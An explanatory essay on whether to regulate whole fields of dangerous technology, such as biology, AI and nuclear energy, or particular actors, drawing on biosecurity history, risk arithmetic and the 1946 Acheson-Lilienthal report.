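# Regulating whole fields of technology rather than particular actors to prevent catastrophe

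## What a technology rule can be aimed at

Field-wide regulation binds everyone who works in a dangerous area of technology to the same rules, no matter who pays for the work. Supervising only particular scientists, companies or government agencies leaves others free to do the same thing unsupervised. Nuclear energy has long had rules specific to the technology. In biology and artificial intelligence (AI), people still disagree about whether such rules make sense and what they should apply to, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

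### Catastrophic risk, dual use and field

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that could devastate human society. In biology, the usual example is a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen that is released by accident or on purpose. For AI, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) cites the misuse of AI to create biological weapons and the loss of human control over an advanced system. The paper also notes that such events have little or no historical record, so their probability is nearly impossible to estimate precisely. Regulators therefore have to act without the accident statistics that exist for cars or aircraft.

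Dual use is the capacity of the same knowledge or tool to serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) shows that official definitions differ somewhat. The European Commission and the United States export regulations define dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses. A 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences focuses instead on the user, contrasting legitimate work with bioterrorism. A research group at the University of Maryland went further and included well-meant research that could do harm by accident. A rule drafted from the first definition would naturally take the form of a list of controlled goods, while one drafted from the Maryland definition would have to cover scientists who intend no harm.

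A case from 2001 shows why the wider definition attracted support. *Dual-Use Threats*, Harris's chapter on biology in the same volume, describes how Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive to control mice unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus. Their published results also indicated how someone might make a new, highly virulent pathogen. In AI, a single product can have both uses. A general-purpose model that drafts legal documents and debugs code might also make it easier to learn how to make a weapon.

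A field is a body of research and production that shares techniques, materials and knowledge. Examples include recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources, and frontier AI development, which builds the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

### Seven possible targets

Wang and colleagues use "regulatory target" to mean the specific thing a regulation is meant to govern. They distinguish it from the regulatory objective, the outcome the regulator wants. For example, a rule on laboratory equipment targets the equipment, and its objective is fewer outbreaks. The two are easy to confuse because almost everyone in this debate has the same objective.

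The narrowest target is an individual scientist. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred "restricted persons" from possessing certain biological agents, and a 2002 statute added personnel checks at laboratories that work with them. A rule can also target a firm. The US Army's 1993 biological defence safety programme, for example, applied to the Army's contractors and subcontractors. Harris's example of a rule aimed at a public agency is a 2001 Department of Defense directive, which set up a process for reviewing whether biological research complied with the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that outlaws such weapons.

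Those are all actor-based rules, which apply because of who someone is. They work well when the regulator can tell the actors apart, which is not always possible in biology. A government agency may fund biodefence research at a private facility, and by 2016 some gene synthesis was taking place at sites where amateurs worked without institutional backing.

An activity-based rule applies because of what someone does. For example, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 made it a crime in the United States to knowingly develop, produce, possess or transfer a biological agent for use as a weapon, regardless of who employs or funds the person doing it.

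Other rules target a product. European Union law on genetically modified organisms, for example, targets crops that breeders have altered with recombinant DNA technology. The EU's AI Act similarly targets general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly by the wide range of distinct tasks they can perform, and it places duties on the companies that provide them. Every rule ultimately binds some person or organisation, and the target only determines what brings them under the rule. Legislators who disagree about whether frontier AI law should start from the company or the model are therefore disagreeing about what triggers the duties.

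A rule can also target a technology's inputs. The US Export Administration Act of 1979, for example, required a licence from the Commerce Department to export dual-use biological agents to most countries. How well such a rule works depends on the input. Most biological agents replicate, so a small seed stock can grow into a large one after an inspector has counted it, and most also occur in nature, in soil or in sick animals. Synthetic DNA, by contrast, comes from suppliers, who can check what customers order. Computer chips are an attractive target partly because they do not reproduce. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists compute, the hardware that developers need to build and run AI, among the targets of AI governance, and says that organisational processes inside a developer could also be targets.

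Finally, a rule can target a whole field. Nuclear safety regulation comes closest to this. Wang and colleagues describe it as a set of rules written for that one technology, which restrict access to nuclear materials and impose safety protocols on nuclear facilities.

### Coverage and breadth

Technology rules differ in coverage, which is whether they bind some actors or all of them, and in breadth, which is how much of the field's work they regulate. A critic who calls the rules on pathogen research too weak could mean that some laboratories fall outside the rules, or that the rules ignore most of what laboratories do. Coverage and breadth vary independently, as the table shows.

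| | Little breadth (one experiment, purpose or use) | Great breadth (most or all work in a field) |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial coverage (some actors)** | State and local bans that keep public bodies from using facial recognition | The 1976 guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which governed recombinant DNA research at institutions with NIH funding for it |
| **Full coverage (everyone in the jurisdiction)** | A ban on one experiment for everyone; the 1989 Act against biological weapons work | Nuclear safety rules on access to materials and on facilities |

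A review of all biology at government-funded universities would belong in the same cell as the NIH guidelines. It would seem strict to a university biologist because it would apply to every project, but a privately funded company could run the same experiments without telling anyone. A universal ban on a single experiment would bind the company too, but it would leave both the company and the university free to do everything else, including similar experiments that nobody thought to ban.

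Changing which activities a rule covers therefore does not answer an objection about which actors it covers, and vice versa. For example, requiring funded universities to submit more kinds of experiments for review does nothing about unregulated private laboratories. Someone worried about the burden on harmless research may not object to a rule that covers every laboratory, as long as it applies to a narrow set of experiments.

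Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at general-purpose AI tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A model that writes children's stories and also screens job applicants raises unrelated concerns in each use. The only features common to all its uses are technical ones, such as model size or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A rule covering every use must therefore rely on these features, which are poor guides to any particular harm. The argument seems right for AI, but it applies to some other fields less well. Nuclear facilities, for example, have a hazard in common, radioactive material, that a broad rule can address directly.

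A rule that covers everyone on paper can still be broken. By early 2016 the Biological Weapons Convention had 173 parties, while nine states had signed without ratifying and fifteen had done neither. It has no meaningful mechanism for checking compliance. The Soviet Union was a party but expanded a secret weapons programme that at its peak involved some 65,000 people, many of them in facilities that appeared to do civilian work. Rules with partial coverage are broken too. A survey after 2001 found scores of institutions out of compliance with the NIH guidelines. Both cases suggest that a rule's formal reach is only an upper limit on its effect, though neither is an argument against full coverage.

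### From registration to prohibition

Rules aimed at the same target can range from very light to very heavy, so regulating a field need not mean prohibiting it. Biological rules in the United States include examples from most of that range.

Registration and reporting are the lightest requirements. A 1996 statute required facilities that sent or received certain human pathogens to register and disclose the transfers, but they could go on working. Prior review is stricter, as under the NIH guidelines, which required a committee to review covered recombinant DNA experiments. The 2002 statute added facility inspections. Under a licensing system, work is unlawful until an official permits it, as with the export of controlled agents. A moratorium stops work for a period or until someone meets a condition, and some people who fear a race between AI companies have called for such a pause. A ban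 has no end date. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but also commits its parties to the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful biology.

Regulators can also combine several instruments within a field. In 2012 the US government revised its list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins under special federal control. It removed 22 agents and toxins, added three viruses and placed 11 agents in a top tier for the greatest risks. A field-wide rule could similarly require everyone to register, and license or prohibit only a small, dangerous part of the field. Opponents of field-wide rules are often thinking of a ban, and some of their objections are weaker when the rule only requires registration.

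### The trouble with "technology" as a legal category

Lawyers have a more basic doubt about whether it makes sense to write a law about a technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW Sydney who has worked on the question for two decades, begins *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* by pointing out that ordinary law already governs conduct with new devices. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or the latest machine. On this view, most inventions require no change in the law.

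The word itself gives little help. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, takes over a definition from the philosopher Donald Schön, under which technology is any tool, technique, product, process or method that extends human capability. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, use nearly the same one. It covers railways and in vitro fertilisation, and it also covers the electric can opener, which never required a statute. What creates legal problems, for Bennett Moses, is that some technologies make new forms of conduct possible. She sorts the problems into four kinds:

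- a new activity may need a special law, whether to ban, restrict or encourage it;
- it may be unclear how existing rules apply to the activity;
- existing rules may take in conduct that they should leave out, or miss conduct that they should take in;
- the assumption behind an existing rule may no longer hold.

A field-wide rule responds to the first problem but is likely to run into the others over time. Regulators define the field by the techniques they know, and the definition stays the same when the techniques change. Wang and colleagues already see this in AI rules that depend on training compute, because developers have found ways to reach the same capability with less of it. A compute threshold could also miss a system that spreads misinformation but took little compute to train, while covering a large climate model.

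A rule aimed at one technology also misses similar harms from other sources, and people sometimes switch to those sources to avoid the rule. According to Wang and colleagues, after the EU singled out recombinant DNA crops, seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes in plants. The resulting crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier. If the public was worried about unsafe food, the law covered only one of the methods that could produce it.

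*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) opposes statutes aimed at specific technological threats, arguing that forecasts of technology are unreliable and that early legislation invites biased enforcement and capture by the regulated industry. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reports that Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, is sceptical of bans on AI techniques because the techniques either are dual-use or do not correspond neatly to identifiable harms. He would aim rules at capabilities instead. Red lines have a better historical record in his account, but whoever draws one must still specify the harm.

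Wang and colleagues also prefer rules about uses and consequences, but they would accept a technology-specific rule if a neutral one is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Their model case is nuclear safety, because contamination is irreversible and a remedy after the event comes too late. This test is demanding, and only some of the work in a field might pass it.

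A carefully drafted rule can stay current for longer. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, without naming any technique, and its parties have reaffirmed at each review conference that this covers later scientific developments. The drawback of defining an offence by purpose is that somebody has to prove the purpose. The US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 required the government to prove it, and in 2001 the PATRIOT Act shifted the burden to the suspect.

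Bennett Moses argues that technology-neutral wording may treat existing technologies fairly and still fail as technology changes, and that the remedy is for agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep adjusting the rules. Someone therefore needs the authority to change what a field-wide rule covers. The US government had that authority over the select agent list in 2012. If a legislature writes a list of techniques or a compute threshold into a statute and gives no agency the power to revise it, the legislature has to pass a new law each time the field changes.

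## The argument for covering the whole field, premise by premise

The argument for field-wide rules has five premises:

1. One actor can be enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. Rules that bind only some actors leave the rest free, and the dangerous work may move to them.
3. Scientists, firms and funding agencies are poorly placed to police themselves.
4. Regulators can define the dangerous field and reach the people who work in it.
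5. The harm that the rules prevent outweighs the benefit that they cost.

Critics dispute different premises, so they want different rules. Critics who doubt that regulators can define a field may still want to ban a short list of experiments at every laboratory in the country. Those who think one or two reckless firms cause most of the danger would rather supervise those firms closely.

### One actor can be enough

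Suppose twenty laboratories have each worked out how to make a virus more contagious, and each must decide whether to publish the method. Nineteen decide it is too dangerous, but the twentieth is more optimistic and publishes, so the others' restraint makes no difference. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise whenever several people can each take a step alone, the step affects everyone, and each person relies on their own judgement of whether it would do more good than harm.

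Someone in the group may take a harmful step even if nobody in it is malicious or unusually careless. People's estimates of the step's benefit vary around the true value, and the person who acts is likely to be the one who overestimates it most. The larger the group, the larger that person's error tends to be. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members should defer to the group to some extent, for example by discussing the step first or following a majority vote. A binding rule imposes similar restraint on those who would never defer voluntarily.

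Bird flu research came close to this pattern in 2011. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) recount in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* that two separate teams modified the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the best laboratory model for human influenza. If one team had decided against the experiment, the other could still have gone ahead.

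The chance of an accident somewhere in a field also grows with the number of people working in it. Let p be the chance that one actor causes a catastrophe over some period, say ten years, and let n be the number of actors. Each actor avoids causing one with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives this last probability for two imaginary fields of twenty actors each.

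| Field | Rule | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty actors at 0.05 | No rule | 64% |
| Twenty actors at 0.05 | Stop ten actors entirely | 40% |
| Twenty actors at 0.05 | Cut all twenty to 0.01 | 18% |
| One actor at 0.5, nineteen at 0.01 | No rule | 59% |
| One actor at 0.5, nineteen at 0.01 | Cut the one risky actor to 0.01 | 18% |
| One actor at 0.5, nineteen at 0.01 | Halve everyone's risk | 32% |

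If the actors are equally risky, shutting down ten of the twenty does less good than making all twenty safer, because the ten that carry on as before still produce a 40% chance of catastrophe together. If one reckless actor accounts for most of the danger, the best rule is an actor-based one that makes that actor as careful as the others. Halving everyone's risk would leave the reckless actor with a 25% chance of causing catastrophe and burden nineteen careful laboratories for little gain.

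However, the actor-based rule only works if the regulator knows which actor is reckless. A regulator who picked one of the twenty at random would usually pick a careful one, and on average the risk would fall from 59% to only about 57%. Halving everyone's risk doesn't require knowing who is reckless. The better choice depends on how unequal the actors are and whether the regulator can tell them apart beforehand.

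The formula also assumes independence, meaning one actor's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. Real laboratories share equipment, training and beliefs. If all twenty relied on the same faulty filter, their disasters would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 64%. If they always failed or succeeded together, it would be 5%. Dependence can also raise the risk, as when one AI company cuts corners to release a product first and its rivals follow. A field-wide rule creates some dependence too, since a mistake in the rule affects everyone who obeys it.

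In some fields, very few actors could cause a catastrophe. Building a nuclear weapon has so far taken the resources of a state, and training a frontier AI model takes a great deal of money and hardware. If a regulator can list the capable actors, it can supervise each one individually, and a rule for the whole field may add little. But the list can grow quickly. When the environmental lawyer Edward Parson wrote *Social Control of Technological Risks*, gene-editing kits were already coming onto the market for about $200. The kits were limited, but enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to be designing microbes at home.

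A different objection is that a careful actor's p is practically zero, so regulators only need to remove the careless ones. The sociologist Charles Perrow, an opponent of nuclear power, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophic accidents are a normal product of complex technical systems. On this view, some accidents would happen even to a careful operator.

The record of nuclear power since then has been better than Perrow's theory would suggest. Parson counts one large-scale failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no projected deaths from radiation. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 killed about 35 people at the time, and about 4,000 more may die early from cancer. Parson credits the good record elsewhere to layers of redundant safety measures, the small number of facilities, the competence of their operators, and near-universal agreement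 that the risks need strict control. He also warns that a few decades may be too short to judge disasters that are meant to be very rare.

This evidence weakens Perrow's theory, but it doesn't support regulating only careless actors. The safety measures apply to nuclear plants generally, so they lower p for every operator at once. Similar measures may be harder to introduce in a field with thousands of small laboratories.

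### Rules on some actors leave the rest free

If a rule covers only some of the people who can do dangerous work, the others can carry on, and the people under the rule may move to a place where it doesn't apply. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, gives the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first person to clone a human. He threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

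Displacement can cancel much of a rule's benefit. In the earlier example of twenty actors with a risk of 0.05 each, a rule that stops ten of them lowers the overall risk from 64% to 40% if their work disappears. If half of that work moves to the ten actors outside the rule, and their risk rises in proportion to the work they do, the overall risk falls only to 54%. If all of it moves, the risk is back at 64%. It would be higher still if the actors taking on the work were less careful than those the rule stopped.

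It is less clear how often dangerous work moves. Seed's threat is weak evidence of what researchers in general would do. Moving a laboratory is expensive, and most scientists have families, colleagues and students where they are. The seed producers' switch to mutagenesis shows that work can shift without anyone leaving the country, but changing a technique is much easier than emigrating.

Parson also points out that partial rules can influence people they do not bind. He thinks that even where private money pays for much of the research, the decisions of public agencies carry enough moral weight to persuade others to follow. This is a serious objection, because a funding condition could then achieve some of the effect of a universal rule with much less burden. But persuasion works best on people who care about their standing with other scientists. It does little to restrain a company that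 works in secret or a researcher who thinks the agency is wrong, and the unilateralist's curse makes that kind of researcher the main concern.

A national rule covers only part of the world, even if it binds everyone in the country. Wilson therefore proposes a single treaty for emerging technologies, starting with bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He wrote soon after the bird flu experiments and thought that, of the three, only bioengineering posed an immediate risk of global catastrophe. He wants every state to join, partly because countries that compete to develop a technology may put speed ahead of safety, and a country that regulates alone may fear for its industry.

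The treaty would set up a body of experts with regulatory authority in all member states. If the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, states would have to restrict or even prohibit it until its supporters answered the concern. The experts could also require permits, set laboratory safety rules and decide which facilities must register internationally and open their records to inspectors. Scientists would need training and would answer to professional bodies modelled on bar associations. The same rules would apply to public and private projects. Member states could overrule the experts by vote.

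The proposal is meant to cover everyone, but the states that most want a dangerous technology have the least reason to sign. Wilson himself warns that if only some states restrict a technology, "rogue states" could gain a monopoly on it. Opponents can cite that warning against any treaty that leaves some states out, since it implies that a partial treaty might be worse than none. That depends on the technology, because a monopoly matters much more for a weapon that gives its owner an advantage than for an experiment that mainly creates a risk to everyone, including the country that performs it.

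### Self-policing by scientists, firms and funders

German institutions disagreed in 2014 about whether scientists should police themselves. The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises parliament and the government, recommended binding legal rules for dangerous dual-use research and a national commission that researchers would have to consult. The German Research Foundation and the National Academy of Sciences preferred to leave the matter to scientists. They later suggested that existing research ethics committees, which review studies on human subjects, could also consider security questions.

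Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, examined whether these committees could oversee dual-use research. She draws on the sociology of professions to argue that society lets a profession govern itself because its members know things that outsiders do not, so the permission extends only as far as their expertise. A German ethics committee has at least six members, usually including a person qualified as a judge, an expert in medical ethics and three people with a background in clinical medicine. They can assess an experiment's scientific merit and its risk to participants, but they have no special knowledge of terrorism or biological warfare. They also have no established connection with the security agencies, which may be unwilling to share secrets with a university committee.

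Professional ethics also deals mainly with the conduct of members, but someone who misuses a published method may not belong to the profession. The scientists on a committee have an interest in letting research go ahead. Salloch concludes that high-risk research needs legal oversight in addition to self-control. She would keep self-control for education, collegial advice and building a sense of responsibility. A voluntary system also covers only the institutions that choose to take part. By March 2018, some German research institutions had set up new committees for security questions, some had given the work to existing committees, and others planned to do neither.

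Journals have similar weaknesses. In 2005 *Science* accepted a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, and the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity unanimously supported publication. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. Evans and colleagues use the case to show that voluntary restraint depends on people who may lack relevant security information and whose careers or profits benefit from publication. Companies have an even more direct interest in releasing what they have made.

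A public funding agency may have a research programme to defend, even though it has no profits to protect. The NIH coordinates the biosecurity board and is also a main sponsor of the kind of research that the bird flu teams carried out, so it can shape the membership of a board that advises on work it supports. In 2014, just as concern about this research was growing, it dismissed the board's founding members, a decision that Evans and colleagues describe as controversial. The timing does not prove a bad motive, but the same decision by an independent body would not have raised the suspicion.

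In *Insidious Insights*, Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues (2022) find the same conflict of interest more widely. In countries that have policies on dual-use research, they write, the agencies that implement those policies typically sponsor the research themselves and lack security expertise. The paper calls for science agencies without such conflicts to update the policies, and for the private sector to take part in the discussion.

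Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that self-governance matters as well as rules imposed from above. She studied do-it-yourself biology, done outside universities and companies, which some researchers fear could harbour lone bioterrorists. Many of its laboratories require members to accept a code of ethics. Some interview applicants or require people to work in pairs or groups, and in 2020 laboratory leaders and safety experts published a biosafety handbook for the community. Members have a strong incentive to behave well because one accident could ruin the whole community's reputation. In 2020 a leading machine learning conference also began requiring authors to discuss the ethical aspects and likely social consequences of their work.

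Sundaram's evidence shows that a good research culture can affect details that an inspector would never see, such as whether a nervous student feels able to ask about a procedure. It is less convincing as a case for doing without universal rules. She notes that all do-it-yourself laboratories are subject to national biosafety and biosecurity law, so their codes add to a legal minimum. Research culture also has the least influence over people who work entirely alone, with no laboratory manager to interview them, and she acknowledges that such people exist.

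The more troubling reply is that outside regulators have bad incentives too. Few people will know if a regulator stops an experiment that would have led to a vaccine, but everyone will blame it if it permits one that causes an outbreak. Evans and colleagues therefore expect regulators to overestimate the dangers of research and underestimate the benefits. The researchers propose making the regulator independent of short-term electoral pressure and staffing it to reduce its incentive to exaggerate. This would not remove all bias, but it would separate the decision about safety from the decision about which projects to fund.

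### Drawing and reaching the boundary

A rule for a field needs a boundary, and some fields have a much clearer one than others. Parson lists AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and cloning among the technologies that are hard to define. Varied methods and aims come to share one name, and people then argue about the name. A law that relies on the name can cover both too much and too little, as a compute threshold can, and it may be easy to get around. Parson notes that researchers readily avoided clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

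Risks can also come from outside the regulated field. Sandbrink and colleagues complain that current policies miss insights that carry over from a harmless virus to a dangerous one, as well as risks from technologies outside biology. Lawmakers could add these to the rules, but each addition makes the field larger and its definition looser. Wilson expects nanotechnology, bioengineering and AI to merge in many areas and sees this as a reason to put all three under one treaty. That would avoid arguments about which treaty applies to a new device, but it would require a definition wide enough to include almost any advanced laboratory, which is the problem Parson describes.

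Timing is a further difficulty. In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma of knowledge and control. When a technology is new, people know too little about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, companies and users depend on it and resist regulation. A field-wide rule is therefore easiest to apply while the field is small and young, which is also when regulators are least able to define what the rule should cover.

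Parson thinks the dilemma is real but that societies have often overcome it. In his account, the most important factor is whether people understand how the harm comes about, which they may do even when the technology is new. If a completely new factory process emits a known pollutant, for example, regulators can measure the pollutant and limit it. The hardest cases, he thinks, are those where the harm comes about in a way nobody had recognised or depends on what people choose to do with a flexible tool. AI and synthetic biology are flexible tools, so regulators will probably know less in advance about their dangers than about those of a new chemical plant.

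Strong control can partly make up for weak knowledge. Nuclear engineers could not calculate every path to an accident, but they could add backup systems, and the facilities were few and easy to find. Parson also considers conditions favourable in scientific research, because public funders control much of it and researchers form small, closely connected communities. His examples include recombinant DNA and the fear that new particle colliders might destroy the Earth. He is cautious about counting these as successes because, where knowledge is very poor, the assessments may have been little more than ritual and people may simply have been lucky.

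For fields where knowledge is likely to stay poor, Parson recommends acting early and accepting some excess control. Governments might have to restrict certain areas of research, or certain uses of a technology, before anyone can say precisely what the right restriction is. The rules would have to be easy to tighten, loosen or redraw, and technical agencies would need authority to decide what they cover. This flexibility addresses the worry that a fixed definition will go out of date. Parson admits that elected bodies would lose some power to experts, and that researchers could no longer assume they may do anything that isn't forbidden.

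### Harm prevented and benefit lost

The harm to be weighed can be enormous. By 2016 health authorities had recorded 854 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, and 52% of the patients had died. The 1918 influenza killed about 2.5% of those it infected. Evans and colleagues estimate that if a strain as deadly as ordinary H5N1 could spread easily between people, a pandemic might kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. They add that the strains the two teams created were less deadly than ordinary H5N1, at least in ferrets.

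With death tolls this large, even very small probabilities matter. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of such a pandemic would mean an expected toll of between 2,000 and 160,000 deaths. That range is so wide that a restriction that seems worthwhile at the high end might seem wasteful at the low end. The probability is also little better than a guess, and changing it by a factor of ten would change both ends of the range by the same factor.

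The benefits are hard to count for a different reason. Nobody can identify the people a missing discovery would have saved. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that climate change, cancer, antimicrobial resistance and future pandemics require science to become much more productive, and that only AI can make it so. He has spent decades building robots that do experiments, so he is not neutral on the question. But if he is even partly right, a rule that slows AI in general would also slow the search for treatments and for defences against the pandemics that the rule's supporters fear.

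Restricting one technology can also increase the use of a worse one. Parson cites estimates that air pollution from coal power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004. Each year's toll was several times the total projected for Chernobyl. He uses the comparison to show how well regulators have managed nuclear risk. But an overly cautious safety rule that makes reactors too expensive to build could add to the deaths from coal by keeping coal plants running longer.

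Supporters of broad rules reply that regulators can later relax a rule that proves too strict, letting researchers resume their work after a delay, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that follows from a lax rule. Wilson relies on this difference when he calls for precaution without proof of danger. But where nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, his experts would prescribe steps against the worst case only if the steps had modest costs and did not take money from other important uses.

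The reply is partly right, but delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies while a treatment waits for approval. Salloch warns that precaution applied alone and inflexibly tends to favour the most restrictive option, and she would combine it with an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Evans and colleagues worry about that comparison too, because scientists who cannot predict how a regulator will weigh their project may drop harmless work to be safe, even though nobody has banned it.

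The proposed solution borrows from American free speech law. The more intrusive a restriction on research, the stronger the justification a regulator should have to give. The strictest restrictions would have to serve a compelling interest, such as preventing a serious pandemic, apply no more widely than that interest requires, and be the least restrictive way to serve it. A ban on one very dangerous experiment might pass this test easily, but a ban on a whole field would usually fail unless its supporters could show that no narrower rule would work.

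### The power needed to bind everyone

A rule that covers everyone blocks some research, and it also requires somebody to have the power to enforce it. That power has to grow as the technology becomes cheaper, because more people can then use it, and inspectors cannot visit a million homes the way they visit a few dozen reactors. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

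Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is an extreme version of this possibility. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon.

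Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. One of his imagined black balls is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from common materials. Others involve states that might each gain from striking first, or very large numbers of people who each do a little damage. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck.

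Bostrom discusses several remedies. Governments could delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. They could also try to change what people want. Where individuals could cause mass destruction, governments could build up preventive policing, in the extreme case through constant surveillance of everybody. Where the danger comes from states, the world could create a form of global government strong enough to stop them. Surveillance and global government would protect against many kinds of black ball, which Bostrom counts in their favour. But as Sundaram stresses, Bostrom also describes many of their drawbacks and accepts that they may be undesirable all things considered.

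Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics and technological progress, replies that such a government would itself be a catastrophic risk. A state that can watch everyone can stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and it might start one to keep its position. He also doubts that governments would steer technology well. He points out that almost every country pays farm subsidies because they benefit a small, well-organised group, even though economists have long known that they are wasteful. He would rather rely on protective technologies such as vaccines and masks, and on many people making separate decisions, so that one mistake does not affect everyone.

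Tabarrok is right that the power to prevent a catastrophe does not guarantee that anyone will use it that way. Liberal governments have misused smaller powers. Evans and colleagues give the example of the restrictions that Stephen Harper's government in Canada placed on scientists whose work bore on climate policy. Tabarrok's alternative is weaker where attack is easier than defence. Someone who wants to release a virus needs to succeed once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people in time. Leaving decisions to many separate individuals is also subject to the unilateralist's curse.

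His objection also has little force against a duty to register, which takes an office and some inspectors and which a corrupt government could hardly abuse. The objection gets stronger as a rule requires more surveillance. Unfortunately, a field-wide rule would need the most surveillance for a technology that anyone can use at home, which is also where supervising a few known actors would do the least good.

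### The case for narrower rules

The main alternative is to regulate only what makes some of a field's work dangerous. Regulators could test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether an AI system can help a novice make a pathogen. They could check users before giving them access to a hazardous tool. Or they could require a person's approval before certain actions, such as a machine running an experiment it has designed. Maas prefers rules about capabilities, and Wang and colleagues prefer rules about uses. Both preferences fit this approach.

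AI in science shows why this approach is attractive. King separates assistants that help with single tasks, agents that carry out long pieces of research on a computer, automated laboratories that choose and run physical experiments, and "AI scientists" that form hypotheses, test them and revise their theories. His own robot Adam did this last kind of work in yeast genetics. He warns that such systems could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, and he calls for rigorous evaluation, full records, accountability and safety measures. A program that summarises papers and a robot that handles viruses both count as AI for science, but only the robot has the connection he worries about, so a rule about that connection could be strict without restricting the program.

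Narrow rules are also easier to lift when the danger has passed. In 2014 researchers found what seemed to be a new form of botulinum toxin with no known antidote, and they agreed to withhold its genetic sequence. Everything else in their field continued as normal. They published the sequence in June 2015, after finding that an existing antitoxin worked. The decision to withhold it was voluntary, but Evans and colleagues see it as a model for restrictions that depend on time and circumstances.

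The arithmetic also supports narrow rules where a small part of a field causes most of the risk. An agency with a hundred inspectors will probably prevent more harm by sending them to the ten most dangerous laboratories than by spreading them across a thousand laboratories. A narrow rule can still bind everyone, so much of the case for full coverage survives even if the attempt to define a whole field fails. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of a field the rules should cover.

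A narrow rule requires somebody to know beforehand which capability, user or action is dangerous, and sometimes nobody does. A list of forbidden experiments drawn up the year before the Australian mousepox work would probably not have included it. The researchers would have passed checks on users, since they were legitimate scientists with a legitimate aim. If all work that alters viruses had to be registered, a regulator would still not have predicted the result, but it would have known which other laboratories were doing similar work and could have warned them.

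## Nuclear energy in 1946 and the plan for one international authority

In 1946 the United States proposed that a single international body should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The proposal, which failed, was an attempt to regulate a whole field while only one country had the weapon. It also gave detailed reasons for thinking that narrower rules would not work.

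Five consultants to the State Department wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity and development agency, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that had appointed them. The report took two points from a declaration that the United States, Britain and Canada had made the year before: there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons, and no country could keep a monopoly on them. The consultants expected the American lead to change profoundly within five to twenty years.

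### Why inspection alone would fail

Barnard and colleagues first tried to design a treaty under which nations would promise not to build atomic bombs, carry on with peaceful atomic work and admit inspectors. This was the obvious solution at the time, but they unanimously gave up on it, mainly because developing atomic power and building a bomb involve many of the same steps. Both need fissionable material, such as plutonium or uranium-235, whose atoms can be split to release energy. A plant making this material would have been legal under the treaty, so an inspector who found one would still have had to work out what its owner intended to do with the material.

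Inspectors would also have to watch every stage on every route from ore to weapon, and know as much about the work as the people doing it. A nation that invented a new process could hide it, because inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory if they don't know the principle it works on. One plant for separating uranium-235 by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors if a nation ran it. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else. They also doubted that talented scientists would want a job looking for bad faith, and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition.

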